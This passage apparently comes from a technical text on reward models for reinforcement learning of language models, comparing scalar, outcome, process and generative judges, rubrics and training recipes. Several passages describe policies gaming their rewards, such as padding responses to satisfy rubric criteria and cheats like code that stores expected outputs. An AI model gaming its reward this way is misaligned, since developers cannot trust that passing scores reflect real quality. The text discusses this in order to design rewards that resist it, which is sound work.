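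Suppose a policy has to compute 12 × 3 + 5 and writes "12 × 3 = 36" and then "36 + 5 = 42". The first step is right and the second is wrong.

| Model | Target in the first step | Target in the second step | Target at the end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | None | None | A lower score than the preferred response |
| Outcome model | 0 at every token | 0 at every token | 0 |
| Process model | "Correct" at the end of the step | "Incorrect" at the end of the step | None |
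| Value model | Reward still to come, at every token | Reward still to come, at every token | Reward still to come |

The outcome model gets a label of 0 for a correct first step when the solution ends incorrectly. Other attempts with the same first step end correctly, so over many solutions the best prediction at a token is the share of attempts that succeed from that point.

An outcome model is very similar to a value model. Lambert says that an outcome model predicts whether each token is correct, while a value model predicts the sum of later rewards. But if the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, that sum is the final label, and both models estimate the chance of success. In practice, they estimate it for different policies. An outcome model learns from a fixed set of solutions, so its estimates apply to the policy that generated them, while a value model trains alongside the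 current policy. A process model differs from both because it judges whether each step is correct, and a step can be correct even if the solution is unlikely to reach the right answer.

An outcome model's score of 0.9 is meant as a 90% probability that the answer is correct, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a scalar reward can't be read that way.

Step labels take a lot of work, because someone has to check every line of reasoning. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that doesn't need them. It is a network of 46 million parameters that takes the policy's hidden states and attention weights as input. Han, Shan and colleagues call it a process reward model, but it gives one score per solution and is trained to rank solutions with correct final answers above those with wrong ones.

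With this score added to ordinary answer checking in reinforcement learning, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose by 2.88 points on average. With GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the gain was 3.35 points, but the average accuracy of a single attempt rose by only 1.44 points. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the corresponding gains were 3.38 and 0.24 points. Part of the 2.88-point average comes from a competition with so few problems that a gain of 6.67 points means two more solved. The extra signal probably helps a little, mostly by making the policy's attempts more varied.

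### Judges that write before they decide

A *generative reward model* keeps the language model's output layer and writes its judgement as text. The developer gives it instructions, the user's request and usually two responses, and it writes an assessment that ends in a verdict such as "A". Any capable chat model can do this from a prompt alone. The developer can train a judge that gives only the verdict by raising the probability of the correct letter. If the judge reasons first, the developer usually trains it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

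*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge, built on Google's Gemma 4, that rates the helpfulness of both responses and then ranks them. In training, a correct ranking earned 4 points and a verdict that the code couldn't read lost 8, a larger penalty than for any readable mistake. The reward also penalised inaccurate ratings and ratings that contradicted the ranking. The ratings mattered because in 78% of groups all the sampled judgements picked the same response, so the judge would have learned nothing from those groups if only the ranking had been rewarded. The training used 262,834 examples and showed every pair in both orders.

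A *rubric* divides the judgement into criteria. Suppose a science answer has to state the right law (weight 5), give units (3) and name an assumption (2). An answer that omits only the units gets a weighted score of 7 out of 10. Chang and colleagues use a stricter rule for instruction following and give the policy a positive reward only if its response meets every criterion. A program checks mechanical criteria such as the number of paragraphs, and a language model checks the rest.

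Chang and colleagues also tried adding criteria for optional content, about ten per prompt. The policy began writing long, repetitive responses to satisfy as many criteria as possible. When they used only the necessary criteria, its final responses became shorter during training.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that policies overfit to fixed rubrics or exploit them, so they train with a changing curriculum of rubrics instead. In creative writing, people preferred the resulting policy to its starting model 70.5% of the time. This comparison shows that the method improves a policy, but not whether a scalar reward would have done better.

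A written judgement takes longer to produce than a scalar score. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 800. A scalar model processes 1,000 tokens per response in one pass. A judge that compares two responses and writes 600 tokens processes 2,400, and it must generate those 600 one at a time. For a group of 16 responses, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements and 288,000 tokens, while the scalar model needs 16,000. *IRPM* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the number of comparisons. A knockout tournament needs roughly n log n, or about 64 here, and comparing each response with a single reference needs about 16.

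### Accuracy on benchmarks

Lambert's textbook says that generative models tend to score below existing reward models on reward-model evaluations. Newer results don't support this as a general claim. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares many models of both kinds on three benchmarks. The table shows some of the strongest, with two versions of the paper's own model at the bottom.

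| Model | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| EvalPlanner, Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Written | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| BR-RM, Qwen, 14 billion | Written | 92.1 | 85.9 | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3, 8 billion | Written | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
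| The same model without reasoning | Verdict only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |

Scalar models still lead on RewardBench, the oldest of the three benchmarks. Generative models lead on RM-Bench, where a good judge has to ignore style. On JudgeBench, the best models of each kind are about equal, because the one-point gap between them is well within the error for 620 pairs. Wu and colleagues trained on only 20,000 examples, whereas Skywork-Reward-V2 used more than 20 million, so writing out the reasoning seems to make up for a lot of data. But the generative models are given both responses together, while a scalar model scores each alone, so part of their advantage may come from direct comparison.

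On RM-Bench, the generative models beat scalar models on the hard pairs but do worse on the easy ones. Wu and colleagues therefore built a model that gives a quick verdict first and reasons only when its confidence is low. It averaged 84.3 on the three benchmarks, compared with 84.2 when it always reasoned, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, where few cases are easy.

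On a narrow subject, a general judge can be much less accurate than a small trained model. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate reviewers' questions about scientific papers, and it matched the experts' labels 53% of the time. The heads they trained on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model matched 72% of the time. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so a current one may do better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached only 53% after fine-tuning on the experts' labels.

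### Which reward trains the better policy

A reward model that ranks responses better doesn't necessarily train a better policy. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same data. The generative model ranked responses much better, but its advantage largely disappeared when each was used to train a policy.

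The likely reason is that they compared each response with a reference response and used the probability of the winning letter as the reward. After the judge writes a page of reasoning, that probability is close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better response and a far better one get almost the same reward.

Counting wins solves this. A response that beats 12 of the other 15 in its group gets a reward proportional to 12. Rewards built from rankings raised the policy's scores from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, and from 52.9% to 57.3% on a broad knowledge test. To save computation, the judge can compare each response with a few fixed "anchor" responses, but with 16 responses this takes fewer comparisons than sorting only if there are fewer than four anchors.

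Judges that reason before giving a verdict may not train better policies. Raychev and colleagues compared them with judges that answer directly, in eight matched settings for story writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size. But policies trained by the direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points. After the peak, policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

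This result is uncertain. The reference judge that supplied the ratings was a direct judge from the same model family, so it may share the direct judges' biases. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with a direct judge in 42 of them, close to half. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The benefit of a larger judge was clearer. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing a direct judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719.

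*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a scalar head against a written verdict. For each criterion in a rubric, a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reads the question, the response and the criterion, and a linear head on the last token's hidden state predicts whether the response meets the criterion. The researchers trained the head on 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled, for about $2.43. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with different judges.

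| Judge | Policy's rubric score | Judging time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.232 | – | – |
| Linear head, 1.7 billion | 0.643 | 2.3 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Written verdict, 8 billion | 0.594 | 25.0 hours | 11.2 hours |

The written judge needed 10.7 times as much judging time, but the whole run took only 1.26 times as long, because many judgements ran in parallel and the other parts of training took no longer. A developer who chooses a scalar head only for speed may save less time than expected.

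The difference in quality isn't a fair comparison of the two formats, because the head had learned from GPT-4o's labels, GPT-4o also graded the final policies, and the written judge had no training. On another set of rubrics, fine-tuning raised a written 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 52% to 90%, slightly above the head's 88%. On the science rubrics used in this experiment, though, the fine-tuned written judge was still much less accurate than the head.

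Larger heads were more accurate on fixed responses but trained worse policies, which scored 0.588 with the 4-billion-parameter head and 0.506 with the 8-billion-parameter head. Xie and colleagues suspect that these heads gave nearly full marks to so many responses that GRPO had few differences to learn from. This fits Razin and colleagues' findings on reward variance.

For code, written judgements seem to be a poor substitute for tests. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that rubrics from a fairly weak model couldn't match test results as a reward for coding agents. In its solution, a stronger model writes a rubric for each task by comparing attempts that passed the tests with attempts that failed, and the developers choose the weights that best reproduce the test results. The rubric can then score an unfinished attempt without running the tests.

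### What published recipes use

Amazon's recipe uses nearly every kind of reward, one stage after another.

| Stage | Source of reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Program checks |
| Coding | Program checks |
| Instruction following | Rubrics, checked by programs and a language model |
| General tool use | A program that inspects the final state |
| Software tasks | Tests |
| Web search | A language model that compares the answer with a known one |
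| Open-ended quality | A scalar reward model |

Chang and colleagues order the stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit the reward, safest first, so that the policy spends the least time training on the riskiest reward. The last stage uses the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3. They added this stage partly because responses had grown longer in the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and because no earlier reward covered harmful or incoherent text.

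This stage raised the model's win rate on difficult general requests from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The official model built on the same base still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%. A scalar reward model, even one from a different family than the policy, can evidently repair much of what program checks do not cover, but maybe not all of it.

DeepSeek-R1's recipe follows a similar order, with program checks first and preference-based training at the end to improve the model's language. For open-ended writing, several other projects have replaced the scalar score. The Indic model uses its trained Gemma judge, and Motwani and colleagues use rubrics. *UniCreative* (2026), a system for creative writing, uses a judge that compares two texts, partly because scalar models tend to reward long-windedness. Program checks are the usual choice for mathematics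 and code in these recipes, but the recipes differ on writing. Scalar reward models are still used, mostly for the part of training that no other method covers.

### A decision procedure

1. **Write a program check if correctness can be computed.** Before training, run it on deliberate cheats, such as a guess, an empty answer and code that stores the expected outputs.

2. **Add a process model only if the route matters.** A tutor's working has to be right at every line, and step labels may be worth their cost. If only the result counts, the check is enough.

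3. **Turn explicit requirements into a rubric.** Programs should check whatever they can, and the rubric should list only what a response must contain.

4. **Use a scalar reward model for overall quality.** It is the cheapest way to score many responses, and its scores can express small and large differences. If it fails on pairs where the worse answer has the better style, try a judge that compares responses, and build the reward from its rankings.

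5. **If a written judge works but is too slow, train a scalar head on its verdicts.** Check that the head's scores still vary between the policy's responses to the same prompt.

6. **Put the reward that is easiest to exploit last, and keep that stage short.** Then repeat the earlier tests, because the last stage changes the same weights. Amazon's model fell from 67.8% to 65.6% on a software benchmark at some point in its last two stages, and nobody had measured it in between.
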